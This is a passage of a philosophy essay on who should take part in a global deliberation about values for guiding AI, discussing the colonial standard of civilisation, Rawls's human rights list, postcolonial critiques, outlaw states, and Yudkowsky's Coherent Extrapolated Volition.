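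Under treaties known as capitulations, Westerners in a country that failed the test answered to their own consuls, so a Chinese judge could not try a British merchant for a crime in Shanghai. Elsewhere Western states took over and justified it by claiming a superior civilisation. The legal scholar Antony Anghie, in an essay for HKW, a Berlin cultural centre, adds that excluded peoples had no part in making the rules but could face war for resisting them. Britain fought China after China tried to suppress the opium trade. No African attended the Berlin conference of 1884–85, though its decisions bound Africans and opened their continent to commercial exploitation.

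Japan did pass the test, after rebuilding its army, bureaucracy and political system on European models. Anghie quotes a Japanese diplomat's reported remark that Europeans admitted his country once it had shown itself their equal "in scientific butchery" by defeating Russia. Admission still did not bring equal influence. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Japan proposed that the League of Nations endorse racial equality. It won eleven of seventeen votes, but Woodrow Wilson, as chair, ruled that the proposal needed unanimity.

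### Rawls's decency criteria beside the old standard

Simpson (2016), in *James Lorimer and the Character of Sovereigns*, points out that Lorimer's division of societies into civilised, barbarous and savage reappears in Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* as a division into liberal, decent and outlaw. Audard (2006), in *Peace or Justice?*, adds that Rawls's hope that decent peoples will gradually become liberal can sound like an echo of the colonial "norm of civilisation". She notes his reply that his terms put no people in an inferior position.

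| | Standard of civilisation | Rawls's decency criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies the test | Western powers, to everyone else | Liberal peoples, at least at first; Rawls names no judge |
| Whose rights it protects | Mainly Westerners abroad | All members of the society |
| How Western a society must be | It needs Western-style courts, laws and customs | It needs no elections or equal liberties |
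| What failing it permits | Foreign courts, unequal treaties, conquest | Exclusion from membership; sanctions, and force in grave cases, against outlaw states; aid for burdened societies |

The large differences in the last three rows count heavily in Rawls's favour. A non-liberal people that passes his test keeps its institutions, and one that fails is not colonized. But his exception for grave violations of human rights has an uncomfortable precedent in Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, who held that kings could punish serious breaches of natural law even when they had suffered no injury themselves. Anderson argues in *The Standard of Civilization* that this licensed Europeans to attack peoples whose customs they considered barbarous. Rawls's short list of rights, which covers wrongs such as slavery and mass murder, leaves much less room for such attacks.

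The resemblance in the first row is harder to dismiss. Rawls criticises his own country, citing American involvement in overthrowing governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran. But he describes no procedure through which Guatemala could have had the United States judged an outlaw state. Anghie accepts that the world needs some way to condemn governments that commit terrible abuses, but he objects that powerful states have tended to decide what counts as uncivilised and then used violence to correct it.

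### One path of progress

John Stuart Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that his principle of liberty did not apply to societies he considered to be in their "nonage", the legal term for childhood that Lorimer later used too. He considered despotism a legitimate way to govern these societies if it aimed at their improvement.

Uday Singh Mehta argues in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999) that liberal support for empire was more than hypocrisy. Liberals like Mill believed that all human beings had the same basic capacities but needed education and good institutions to develop them, so they could believe in universal freedom and still tell Indians to wait for it. Mehta prefers Edmund Burke, the conservative critic of the East India Company, because Burke took seriously the lives Indians already led.

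In *Provincializing Europe* (2000), the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty criticises the view that history happens "first in Europe, then elsewhere". He argues that it put colonised peoples in a "waiting room" of history, as not yet ready to govern themselves. India rejected this view after independence by giving all adults the vote when most of them could not read. Chakrabarty does not want to discard European thought, which he considers both indispensable and inadequate.

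MacAskill also treats moral history as a story of improvement in his case for a long reflection, which starts from Aristotle's mistake about slavery. But he thinks everyone, including Western philosophers, still has moral progress to make. The colonial pattern would return only if some participants decided that they had already made that progress and should teach the rest.

Amy Allen criticises discourse ethics in *The End of Progress* (2016). She separates the hope that the future will be better from the claim that history has been progress leading up to us. Habermas needs the second, she argues, because he defends his principles partly as the result of a learning process that went furthest in modern Europe. People from supposedly traditional societies therefore enter the dialogue with more to learn. Forst relies on practical reason instead of history, but Allen objects that ideas of reason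 have also been used to cast women and colonised peoples as irrational. She would keep the commitments to equality and freedom without claiming that they rest on a foundation above all cultures.

In *The Justification of Progress and the Progress of Justification* (2019), Forst replies that people who resist a foreign idea of progress object that others have decided for them without adequately justifying the decision to them. He argues that this protest already appeals to the right to justification. On his account, a change counts as progress only if the people subject to it can help determine what progress means.

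This reply is strong on what was wrong with colonialism, since "our tradition happens to reject it" is a weak argument against a coloniser from another tradition. It does less to answer Allen's practical worry, because someone in the deliberation still has to recognise a protest as a reason, and people trained in one tradition may fail to do so.

### Speaking in terms that others recognise

In *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988), Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak uses "subaltern" for people so far from power that society offers them no recognised way to make themselves heard. She discusses the British ban on sati, the burning of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres. The British presented themselves as rescuers, and some Indian men answered that the widows wanted to die. Spivak could not find the women's own testimony in the record.

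Spivak's other case is Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who hanged herself in Calcutta in 1926. She waited until she was menstruating, apparently so that nobody would blame an illicit pregnancy. She had belonged to a group fighting for independence and could not bring herself to carry out an assassination. Years after the facts came out, relatives still attributed her death to a love affair. Spivak concluded that the subaltern cannot speak, and later explained that she meant speech fails when nobody can take it in.

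A few cases can't show that such failures are inevitable, but they do show that inviting people and letting them speak may not be enough. Chakrabarty gives an example that is closer to a debate about values. The Santals, an indigenous people who rebelled against British rule in 1855, said that their god had told them to fight. A modern historian can write that they believed this, but not that a god started the rebellion. If someone told a global assembly that God forbids artificial minds, the assembly would probably also record this as a belief rather than accept it as a fact.

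### One world or many

Walter Mignolo, an Argentine theorist, and Arturo Escobar, a Colombian anthropologist, go further and think that peoples can differ about what exists as well as about what is good. To a mining company, a mountain is rock with gold in it, while to some Andean communities it is a living being to whom they have obligations. If the participants in a deliberation treat the communities' view as only a belief about the mountain, they have already accepted the company's view of what the mountain is.

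In *Designs for the Pluriverse* (2018), Escobar argues for a *pluriverse*, meaning many worlds that coexist without one setting the terms for all. He and Mignolo draw on the Zapatistas, an indigenous movement in southern Mexico that called for "a world where many worlds fit".

A dispute of this kind arose in January 2024, when a private American lander carrying human ashes launched for the Moon despite objections from the Navajo Nation, which regards the Moon as sacred. The lander never reached the surface. An assembly that asked how humanity should use the Moon would have left out the Navajo Nation's question of whether the Moon is there to be used.

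Pluriversality is difficult because its many worlds share one planet. A rule that no world may destroy another has to apply to all of them, and Mignolo accepts this when he calls pluriversality a universal project. The rule looks much like Forst's ban on claiming for yourself what you deny to others. The worlds also couldn't each have their own answer about an AI system powerful enough to affect them all.

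### Cultural assumptions in AI ethics

Three papers published in 2026 apply similar criticisms to AI. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) argues that attempts to make AI systems reflect many people's values can still involve "ontological flattening", in which developers turn a contested local meaning into a fixed technical category that nobody affected can challenge. His evidence comes from existing literature, 11 expert interviews and three of his own earlier projects on city streets.

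One project worked with 30 community organisations over two years to produce 634 concepts for good public spaces, which workshops reduced to six criteria. The researchers then trained an image generator on 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. People preferred its images more often than the original model's, but neutral judgments remained common, and training by majority vote could not record the reasons for them. In another project, a model rated how inclusive streets were from photographs. Its ratings favoured streets that looked attractive, although residents had also talked about acceptance and belonging.

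Mushkani concludes that producing varied outputs is different from giving people authority over the categories, including the right to pause or veto a project. He presents the cases as illustrations and has not shown that his proposed audit improves results.

For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 AI experts from 10 countries and asked them to define five common values in their own cultural context. The experts gave the values other meanings rather than rejecting them. They described privacy as something that families and communities hold together, and fairness as a matter of who has access to a technology at all. Oguine and colleagues call these differences "translation gaps". They warn that consulting communities without giving them a veto can become "participatory extraction", in which a global system absorbs local knowledge while the system's owners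 keep control.

The sample was small and included nobody based in China, India or the Middle East. The paper also attributes a remark about Māori families to a participant it lists under Bangladesh. The participants were professionals who already knew the vocabulary of AI ethics, so the study provides little evidence about the people Spivak had in mind.

In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) uses seven concepts from anthropology to question how developers think about values, but reports no new data. She identifies their assumptions that they can infer values from behaviour and quantify them, that the resulting numbers capture what matters, and that a precisely defined value is suitable to maximise. Her best example is Clifford Geertz's study of cockfighting in Bali, where a man might bet much of his annual income on a bird that was likely to lose. An observer who knew only the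 bets would think him irrational, but Geertz found that the betting expressed loyalty and protected the man's standing.

This criticism applies more to systems that learn from people's choices than to systems that follow written principles, though people still have to write those principles. Schmer-Galunder also observes that people in many societies believe one becomes a person through relationships. For them, an assembly of separate individuals, of the kind Pogge's view suggests, would not be a neutral starting point. She admits that her discipline developed many of its concepts while serving colonial governments.

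### Who owns universal ideas

The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò thinks that much of this literature concedes too much to Europe. In *Against Decolonisation* (2022), he supports decolonisation in the sense of ending foreign rule, but rejects the demand that Africans give up every idea that arrived with it, because he thinks an idea's origin does not settle who owns it. Africans who took up individual rights and representative government had their own reasons and adapted what they took. Táíwò thinks that calling this mental colonisation denies that they could think for themselves.

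Táíwò argues in an earlier book that colonial rule interrupted such efforts. In 1871, for example, Fante leaders in what is now Ghana wrote a constitution with a representative assembly, and British officials arrested them. On this reading, the trouble with empire was that Europeans refused to apply universal principles to everyone. Táíwò's argument shows that such principles can belong to anyone, but not that everyone who adopted them was free to refuse. Japan, for example, reformed under threat.

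A related reply is that rejecting universal standards can weaken dissenters within non-Western societies. In *Prophets Facing Backward* (2003), the Indian philosopher of science Meera Nanda argued that academic attacks on universal reason had helped Hindu nationalists. More recently, the lawyer J. Sai Deepak has used decolonial theory to defend the idea of India as a Hindu civilisation with its own standards. If equality is merely Western, an upper-caste conservative can dismiss a Dalit's demand for it as something learned from the British. Governments that appealed to "Asian values" dismissed their critics in much the same way.

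B. R. Ambedkar's career complicates both sides of this dispute. Ambedkar, who was born into a caste that others treated as untouchable, studied in New York and London and led the drafting of India's constitution. He relied heavily on the language of equal rights to fight caste. But he said he had taken liberty, equality and fraternity from the Buddha, not the French Revolution.

### Taking part, and declining to

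None of these critics planned a long reflection, and Mignolo would probably see it as one more Western design for the world. But their arguments suggest conditions for a better one. If organisers excluded societies for their conduct, they would have to apply the same test to the host, and the judges would have to include people from the societies being judged.

Participants would also need to join before anyone had fixed the questions. The Navajo could then ask whether people may alter the Moon at all, rather than only comment on plans to alter it. Giving every people a veto would bring back deadlock. Mushkani would limit views that deny others equal standing, provided that those who set the limits gave public reasons and allowed appeals. These limits are sensible, but even a pluralist forum would then rest on a norm of equal standing that some traditions reject.

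People could speak in their own languages and through stories or ceremonies, and check the record of what they said. They might also reach a bargain without saying they believe in its principles. Audard notes that many cultures value negotiation highly, and thinks compromise can protect the self-respect of people who would feel humiliated by having to adopt someone else's convictions. Rawls would worry that such a bargain might collapse when the balance of power changed.

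Finally, a people could decline to take part. In *Mohawk Interruptus* (2014), the Mohawk anthropologist Audra Simpson describes members of her community who refuse Canadian and American citizenship because accepting it would concede that those states have authority over them. Refusal can hurt the people who refuse. In 2010 the Haudenosaunee lacrosse team, which represents the Mohawk and five other nations, missed the world championship in England because Britain would not accept its passports.

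Refusal would be a real option only if organisers did not treat absence as consent. They would have to keep a place open for those who stayed away and keep considering how decisions affected them. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean drive off visitors with arrows, and Indian law forbids outsiders to approach, so nobody could ask them to send a delegate.

A country that stayed out of the deliberation would still be subject to a ban on settling space, because its rockets would affect everyone else. And when a government refuses for its whole population, it may be silencing citizens who wanted to take part.

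## Human rights as a condition of entry

A government that joins a deliberation on behalf of its whole population may have silenced some of those people. Organisers could therefore admit only governments that respect human rights, but they would have to decide which rights count. Rawls offers a short list that leaves out much of the UN General Assembly's *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948). Buchanan calls Rawls's discussion "deeply revisionist" in *The Egalitarianism of Human Rights* (2010).

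### What the list contains

Rawls names four rights in §8 of *The Law of Peoples*:

- *Life*, including the means of subsistence and security
- *Liberty*, meaning freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, and enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought
- *Property*, meaning personal property
- *Formal equality*, meaning that the law treats similar cases similarly

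He presents these as examples, and in §10 he adds the security of ethnic groups from mass murder and genocide. Formal equality is a weak requirement, because a law that bars Christians from becoming judges can meet it as long as officials apply the law to all Christians alike.

In a footnote, Rawls sorts some articles of the Universal Declaration:

| Articles | Subject | Rawls's view |
|---|---|---|
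| 1 | Everyone is born free and equal in dignity and rights | A liberal aspiration |
| 3–18 | Life, freedom from slavery and torture, fair trials, movement, marriage, property, conscience and others | "Human rights proper", subject to questions of interpretation |
| 19–21 | Expression, assembly, taking part in government | Not mentioned |
| 22 and 23 | Social security, equal pay for equal work | These presuppose particular kinds of institutions |

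Rawls's list of human rights therefore omits the right to vote, equal liberty of conscience, and free expression as a right in itself. Decent peoples must let their members dissent, but Rawls treats this as part of consultation. The requirement does not clearly entitle anyone to publish a newspaper or speak to foreigners.

The footnote sets a stricter test than the four rights do. Saudi Arabia abstained in the UN vote on the Declaration, partly because of objections to equal rights in marriage (Article 16) and the right to change one's religion (Article 18), both of which Rawls counts as human rights proper. Article 7 forbids discrimination "in violation of this Declaration". Read literally, that would restore the right of equal access to public service (Article 21), which Kazanistan denies to non-Muslims. Rawls must be relying on his proviso about interpretation, but he doesn't explain how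 it works.

Rawls gives human rights three roles. A society must respect them to count as decent. If it respects them, other peoples may not use force or sanctions against it. The rights also limit how much variety peoples have to accept in one another. The first role already makes respect for human rights a condition of entry, though to the Society of Peoples and not to a debate about values.

### Why Rawls stops there

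Rawls argues that the human rights he proposes are necessary for any system of social cooperation. Where rulers regularly violate them, people obey only from fear, as slaves do. He justifies these rights both because liberal societies include them among their own citizens' rights and because societies organised around groups need them so that members can carry out their duties. Neither justification depends on the claim that people have equal worth in the eyes of God, which some decent peoples might reject as Western.

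This explains why the four rights are on the list, but, as *Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples* (Katzer, 2022) points out, it doesn't explain why others are left off. Buchanan also objects that people can cooperate under extreme inequality. *Which Rights are Basic Rights?* (Cuffaro, 2007) illustrates this objection with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers keep order mostly without force.

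Many readers think Rawls kept his list of human rights short because violations can justify intervention. Bernstein (2011), in *Law of Peoples*, says Rawls wanted a meaning of "human rights" suited to international law and thought states could sometimes use pressure or force to defend those rights. Katzer doubts that this explains the list. Rawls says that respect for the rights rules out intervention, but it doesn't follow that every violation permits it, and Katzer finds it implausible that Rawls would send troops to secure the practice of a particular religion. Rawls also opposes paying decent peoples to liberalise, which a fear of unnecessary wars would not explain.

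Katzer's own explanation is that Rawls was weighing two values. Liberal peoples want just institutions everywhere, but they should also respect other peoples' attachment to their own political culture. Self-determination can outweigh liberal justice, but only in a society that protects its members' good, and the short list of human rights sets that limit.

Katzer considers this the best reading of Rawls but finds the argument inconclusive. Self-determination usually means freedom from outside control, and a country that turns down a subsidy still controls its own affairs. Existing human rights treaties also don't fit Rawls's account, because governments officially support them and press one another to comply, but rarely use force. Liberal peoples might even welcome some outside oversight in case an anti-liberal party wins power at home. Katzer concludes that a reasonable person could accept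 either Rawls's list or a longer one.

### Two kinds of minimalism

The writer Michael Ignatieff favors an even shorter list of human rights than Rawls does. He thinks human rights should protect people mainly from killing, torture and other physical cruelty, because only a very short list could win universal assent. The philosopher Joshua Cohen, in *Minimalism About Human Rights* (2004), calls this view *substantive* minimalism and rejects it. He defends *justificatory* minimalism, which keeps the reasons for human rights independent of any one religion or philosophy but allows a fairly long list.

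Cohen bases human rights on membership. A society treats someone as a member if it gives due consideration to her good when it makes decisions. People from different traditions can support this view for their own reasons. A Confucian may think of a person mainly as a son, a neighbour or an official with duties to others. He may still demand protection from arbitrary arrest, because a man in prison can't look after his parents. A Muslim may hold that people can misinterpret God's law and that only God can give final judgment, and so may favour rights even for people whose beliefs seem mistaken.

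Küng looked for what the traditions already have in common. Cohen would instead work out a reasonable standard first and then hope that each tradition could find grounds for it, perhaps by developing its own ideas. The Catholic Church, for example, long taught that error has no rights, but at the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s it accepted religious freedom on the basis of human dignity, an idea it had always held but now understood differently.

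In *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?* (2006), Cohen counts dissent, expression and conscience among human rights, because people need them to govern themselves collectively. He leaves out an equal vote, although he believes that justice requires democracy everywhere. He argues that a society without equal votes can still represent all its members' interests, let them appeal against decisions and explain those decisions publicly. Outsiders, he adds, should not use force to overturn laws that a society's members ought to obey, and people who accept that others may reasonably disagree should not hold every society to their own full idea of justice. The philosopher Pablo Gilabert replies that Cohen has not ruled out a human right to democracy, and offers some considerations in favour of one.

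There may also be a practical case for a short list. Robert Mark Simpson (2021) argues in *Minimalism, Determinacy, and Human Rights* that minimalism has an advantage if we want a theory of human rights to give determinate answers. Organisers deciding whom to admit would want such answers, since a vague test would let them keep out governments they disliked.

### Too short, or too Western

Buchanan argues that a society could respect every right on Rawls's list while keeping a hereditary caste barely above subsistence, barring women from school and politics, and seldom letting them leave the house. Cuffaro answers that such a society would violate the right to freedom of movement in Article 13 of the Declaration, and that Rawls's right to subsistence includes minimum economic security. This is a good answer on confinement to the home but a weaker one on schooling, which the Declaration covers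 in Article 26, outside the range of articles Rawls accepts. Cuffaro can say only that freedom of thought seems to presuppose some education.

Buchanan (2018) thinks international human rights law should secure everyone's equal basic status as well as the conditions for a decent life. Rawls's list of human rights does more to secure those conditions than to secure equal status. Beitz expected the content of human rights to be one of the main practical differences between Rawls and the cosmopolitans.

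Asian governments, including those of China, Indonesia, Iran and Singapore, raised the opposite objection at a meeting in Bangkok in 1993. In the Bangkok Declaration they accepted that human rights are universal, but wanted each region's history, culture and religion taken into account. They opposed making development aid conditional on human rights or using those rights for political pressure. Leaders such as Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew and Malaysia's Mahathir Mohamad defended "Asian values", by which they meant putting order, family and community ahead of individual liberties. More than a hundred non-governmental organisations from Asia and the Pacific also met in Bangkok and declared that human rights had roots in many cultures.

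Amartya Sen, the Indian economist and philosopher, replied to the governments in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). He argued that a continent with about 60% of the world's people has no single set of values. The Indian emperor Ashoka called for religious toleration in the third century BCE, and the Mughal emperor Akbar practised it in the sixteenth century, when the Inquisition was active in Europe. Confucius advised officials to tell a ruler the truth even if it offended him. Europe had its own defenders of order and discipline, such as Plato. Sen also saw little evidence that authoritarian rule made countries richer.

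Sen's examples are good evidence that toleration is not peculiar to the West, but weaker evidence that the same is true of equal rights, because Ashoka and Akbar granted toleration as emperors and could have withdrawn it. But Rawls doesn't need equal rights for his list. The dispute over Asian values was largely about press freedom, political opposition and elections, which he leaves off the list, so a government could share Lee's views and still accept the four rights.

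Katzer adds that a norm is parochial if people apply it to everyone without examining the reasons for and against it, not merely because one tradition accepted it first. This makes any condition of entry awkward, because the organisers would have to settle on a list of rights before the global deliberation, which would be the natural place to examine those reasons.

### Human rights as a basis for aligning AI

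Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, proposed a different use for human rights in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He asked which values AI systems should follow when people disagree about morality, and thought they should follow principles that people with different beliefs could all endorse. Human rights were one candidate, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have all found reasons to support them. He also considered choosing principles from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, or combining people's views through voting or similar methods.

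Anthropic tried something like the first option in 2023, when it published a list of principles, drawn partly from the Universal Declaration, for training its AI model, Claude. One principle was that the model should prefer answers that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". That wording comes from Article 1, which Rawls had set aside as a liberal aspiration, so the company was asking for more than the consensus he thought possible. In 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a longer document explaining the reasons for the values it wants Claude to have.

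In 2023 Gabriel and several colleagues, led by Laura Weidinger, published five experiments with 2,508 people that tested the veil of ignorance. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who did not know their own position in the group were more likely to want the assistant to help the worst-off member first. In 2025 Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argued that AI should follow principles that come from fair processes, which must be justifiable to the people affected.

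Human rights would rule out some uses of AI, such as helping a government to enslave a minority. They offer much less guidance on what to do with other galaxies, or on whether artificial minds have rights. If Gabriel and Keeling are right that the process matters, the participants need whatever rights make it fair.

### What deliberation requires

Neither Rawls nor Cohen drew up a list of human rights for a humanity-wide deliberation, but Cohen's method suggests one. He includes the rights that a society needs to govern itself, so by the same reasoning this list should include the rights that people need to deliberate.

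The most obvious requirement is *safety for speakers*. Participants need to know that nobody will punish them or their families for what they say, including after they return home. Cao Shunli, a Chinese activist, campaigned for citizens to help write China's human rights report to the UN. In September 2013 the authorities detained her at Beijing airport as she was leaving for a training course in Geneva. She became seriously ill in custody and died the following March.

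Participants also need *access to information*. Article 19 includes a right to seek and receive ideas "regardless of frontiers", but Rawls's range stops at Article 18. A Chinese participant who had never been able to read about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would know less than the others about what one-party rule can involve. Participants who speak for others also need *freedom to confer*. A delegate can't report what Omani fishermen think about AI if the fishermen are afraid to discuss politics.

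A deliberation about values also needs freedom to change one's mind. In Saudi Arabia and Iran, a court can sentence someone to death for leaving Islam. A participant from either country could defend her faith, but could not safely admit that someone else's argument had persuaded her. The others would not be able to tell whether she still believed what she was saying.

This list does not include an elected government, because a king's subjects can argue as well as a republic's citizens if the king leaves them alone. Schooling would help people take part, but organisers should not exclude people whose government has kept them out of school, as the Taliban have done to girls in Afghanistan. The list therefore protects speech more than Rawls's does, but it is shorter than a full set of liberal rights. It may still look Western to a scholar who thinks that believers should not be free to leave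 the true faith.

### Governments that would fail

Some governments would fail even if entry required only Rawls's four rights. A UN commission found in 2016 that Eritrea's indefinite national service amounted to enslavement. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity.

A condition strict enough to protect speech would exclude many more peoples, including the three countries that Förster identified as possible decent peoples, and would leave Rawls's category of decent peoples almost empty. In 2012 a court in Qatar sentenced the poet Mohammed al-Ajami to life in prison for his poetry, though the emir later pardoned him. Oman makes it a crime to insult the sultan. In 2020 prosecutors in Singapore charged an activist with illegal assembly for standing alone in public with a picture of a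 smiley face.

Democracies would also have trouble meeting a human rights condition. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted 361 journalists in prison on 1 December 2024, and Israel held more of them than any country except China. Access Now, a digital rights group, recorded 84 internet shutdowns in India that year. The United States held Abu Zubaydah, a Palestinian it suspected of terrorism, for more than twenty years without charging him, contrary to the ban on arbitrary detention in Article 9. Excluding China and India alone would remove about 35% of humanity.

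A short list of human rights makes sense for intervention, because every added right is another possible reason for sanctions or war. Refusing a government a seat does much less damage, but that may not justify a longer list. Exclusion also harms self-determination, the value that Katzer finds behind Rawls's list, because the decisions could still affect a people whose government stayed outside.

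Organisers could avoid much of this problem by asking less of governments. To join, a government would have to let participants travel, give them uncensored access to the proceedings and promise not to punish them, but it would not have to protect free speech throughout its territory. If individuals took part in their own right, organisers could also hear from exiles and accept anonymous contributions without waiting for any government to qualify.

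The Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 agreement on security and cooperation, is a partial precedent. The Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other countries signed it, and it included promises about freedom of thought and the exchange of information. The Soviet government did not have to respect those freedoms before joining the talks. Soviet newspapers printed the full text, and in 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to report when the government broke these promises. He was soon in a labour camp, and in 1982 the group disbanded because the authorities had imprisoned or exiled most of its members. The agreement gave dissidents a basis for holding their government to account, but it didn't keep them safe. A deliberation could go further by suspending a government's say whenever it punished a participant, while continuing to hear from its people.

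## Unreasonable doctrines and outlaw states

Suspending a government's say when it punishes a participant might deter a government that wants to keep its seat. It would do less to stop a government that persecutes people as settled policy, or a movement that mainly aims to take away other people's freedom. Rawls thought liberal societies should contain such movements at home and refuse to tolerate such governments abroad. Others have argued for counting everyone's values, including those of fanatics.

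### What makes a doctrine unreasonable

In §9 of *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls judges a society's religion or philosophy partly by the liberty of conscience it allows. A fully reasonable doctrine accepts full and equal liberty of conscience, and a fully unreasonable one denies it entirely. Rawls places traditional doctrines that allow some, but not full, liberty of conscience between the two. One example is Kazanistan's official Islam, which keeps Christians out of the highest offices.

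Rawls was stricter about unreasonable doctrines within liberal societies. In *Political Liberalism*, he wrote that some doctrines will always reject one or more democratic freedoms, and that liberals have the practical task of containing them "like war and disease". Pennanen notes in *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior* that Rawls never specified what containing them means.

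Oddly, these standards together imply that Norway should contain the doctrine of a Norwegian party that wants to reserve high office for Lutherans, but should treat a government like Kazanistan's, which reserves high office for Muslims, as an equal. Rawls could answer that the party threatens Norway's constitution and Kazanistan doesn't. That answer would be weaker in a global deliberation, where the party and the government would both be trying to influence the same decision.

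### What unreasonable citizens may still claim

Political liberals disagree about how early a state may act against unreasonable doctrines. Many readers think Rawls would restrict illiberal political speech only in an emergency, since he held that suppressing it always suspends democracy in part. The philosopher Jonathan Quong would let a state act sooner to stop unreasonable ideas from spreading.

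Quong calls people unreasonable if they reject any of three ideas: that society should be a fair system of cooperation, that citizens are free and equal, and that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live. He told Marshall in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection* that a liberal state does not have to justify its basic principles to such people. But they remain members of the political community, with the same rights as everyone else.

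Quong thinks people have no protected right to pursue unreasonable aims. In his view, neo-Nazis have no more right to march through the streets denying other citizens' equality than to steal those citizens' property. He adds that the state should still be very wary of stopping them, because governments easily abuse such powers. According to Pennanen, Quong thinks reclusive communities such as the Amish do not threaten the liberal order. He worries more about politically active groups, and about schooling that damages children's sense of justice.

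Pennanen collects several objections. One is that it may be almost impossible to tell whether a threat is real. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has warned that people who discuss politics only with those who agree with them often become more extreme, so keeping views out of public debate could make them more dangerous. The political theorist Matt Sleat accepts that people dividing a cake fairly may ignore someone who wants all of it, but he doubts that this explains why they may force that person to accept a fair slice.

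Quong was writing about liberal societies. If organisers applied his view to a humanity-wide deliberation, a man who thinks women should obey men could speak and vote like anyone else, but the other participants would not have to count that belief as an objection to the result. This seems better than excluding him, particularly since organisers who judged whole communities by their doctrines might also exclude the women he knows.

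### When other peoples may act against a state

Rawls counts a state as an outlaw if it persecutes a minority, even if it is not aggressive (§13, footnote). A liberal society also becomes an outlaw state if it goes to war for wealth or empire.

Rawls thinks other peoples should begin by exposing an outlaw state's abuses in a common forum, perhaps at the United Nations. He believes even outlaw regimes care somewhat about such criticism, but that it is unlikely to change them by itself. Other peoples may also refuse these regimes economic help and exclude them from arrangements that benefit the members. If an outlaw state's expansion seriously endangers other peoples, they may fight in self-defence.

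Rawls is more cautious about using force against a state that harms only its own people. He imagines a developed society resembling the Aztecs, which leaves its neighbours alone but enslaves its lower class and sacrifices some of the young slaves in its temples. In his view, other peoples should try to convince its rulers that they cannot join in international cooperation while this continues, and that joining would benefit them. If persuasion fails, other peoples may impose sanctions. Military intervention becomes acceptable only if the abuses are egregious and sanctions have not worked.

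Rawls hopes to bring every outlaw state into the Society of Peoples eventually, but says that philosophy has little to add about how to do this and that success depends partly on luck. His method also depends on the outlaw state wanting something from other countries, as his Aztec-like society wants trade. A government with very powerful AI might want much less from them, which would weaken every measure short of war.

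### The regime and its people

In §14 Rawls distinguishes an outlaw state's leaders from its soldiers and civilians. He holds that the leaders and officials who started a war are criminals, along with the elites who helped them. Ordinary soldiers are not responsible for the war, but well-ordered peoples may attack them, having no other means of defence. Civilians are not responsible either, because the state often keeps them ignorant and feeds them propaganda. This holds even if some of them knew better and still supported the war. Rawls therefore considered the 1945 bombings of Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki very grave wrongs.

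Rawls didn't use this distinction to give the people of an outlaw state a voice of their own in the Society of Peoples. But his reasoning suggests that they should have one in a humanity-wide deliberation. If civilians are not to blame for a war that their rulers began, it is hard to see why their rulers' crimes should exclude them from helping to decide everyone's future.

### The case for excluding nobody

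In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to include everyone. An extremely capable AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where these predicted wishes agree. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, the AI would predict that he would want box B if he knew more.

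Under this proposal, the AI predicts where people's thinking would lead, so nobody has to deliberate, and even the values of someone who has never heard of AI can count. Yudkowsky called parts of the essay obsolete before he had finished it, and Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, warns that the proposal is far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. His reasons for including everyone do not depend on the technology, though, and they also apply to deliberation among living people.

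One reason to include non-liberal peoples is that whoever builds an AI guided by this deliberation has no right to decide the future for everyone else. Yudkowsky described programmers as ordinary people who deserve no more of a vote than anyone else. If they built in their own moral principles, they would also make their mistakes permanent. Ancient Greek programmers, for example, might have committed humanity to glorious death in battle.

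His other main reason is that a fair rule gives people less cause to fight over who builds the AI. He imagines programmers from al-Qaeda who are skilled enough to build one and humble enough to fear their own errors. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew doing the same work. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless. The best they could do is tell him not to trust his present opinions and to take account of the whole world. If that is good advice for him, they should follow it themselves.

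Arbital adds that "everyone now alive" is the obvious group for people to agree on, because anyone who proposes a smaller group has to explain why others should accept it. "Everyone now alive" includes small children and uncontacted tribes, partly because they will have to live in the resulting future.

This works better as an argument about fairness than as a prediction of peace. An early reply, *SIAI CV critique*, complained that Yudkowsky dismissed the politics of who designs the AI. A reader's comment on the Arbital page points out that equal weight for everyone would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators who now have the most. If the aim is to leave nobody with a reason to break away, these groups might need more than an equal share. So might a dictator with advanced AI, who would be giving up almost everything for one vote among eight billion.

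### Cruel aims

If everyone's values count, so do the values of people who want others to suffer. Yudkowsky hoped that better knowledge and reflection would remove much of this cruelty. A man may want to kill an enemy out of hatred but also wish he were free of hatred, and the AI would give weight to that wish. This would not help with a persecutor who has thought carefully about his cruelty and approves of it.

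Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that 80% of humanity would turn out to be selfish even after all this, and would, for example, let people create and torture conscious beings. He still refused to write a list of rights into the AI, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong and thought programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. But he would let the programmers switch the AI off. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who could only accept or reject the predicted outcome.

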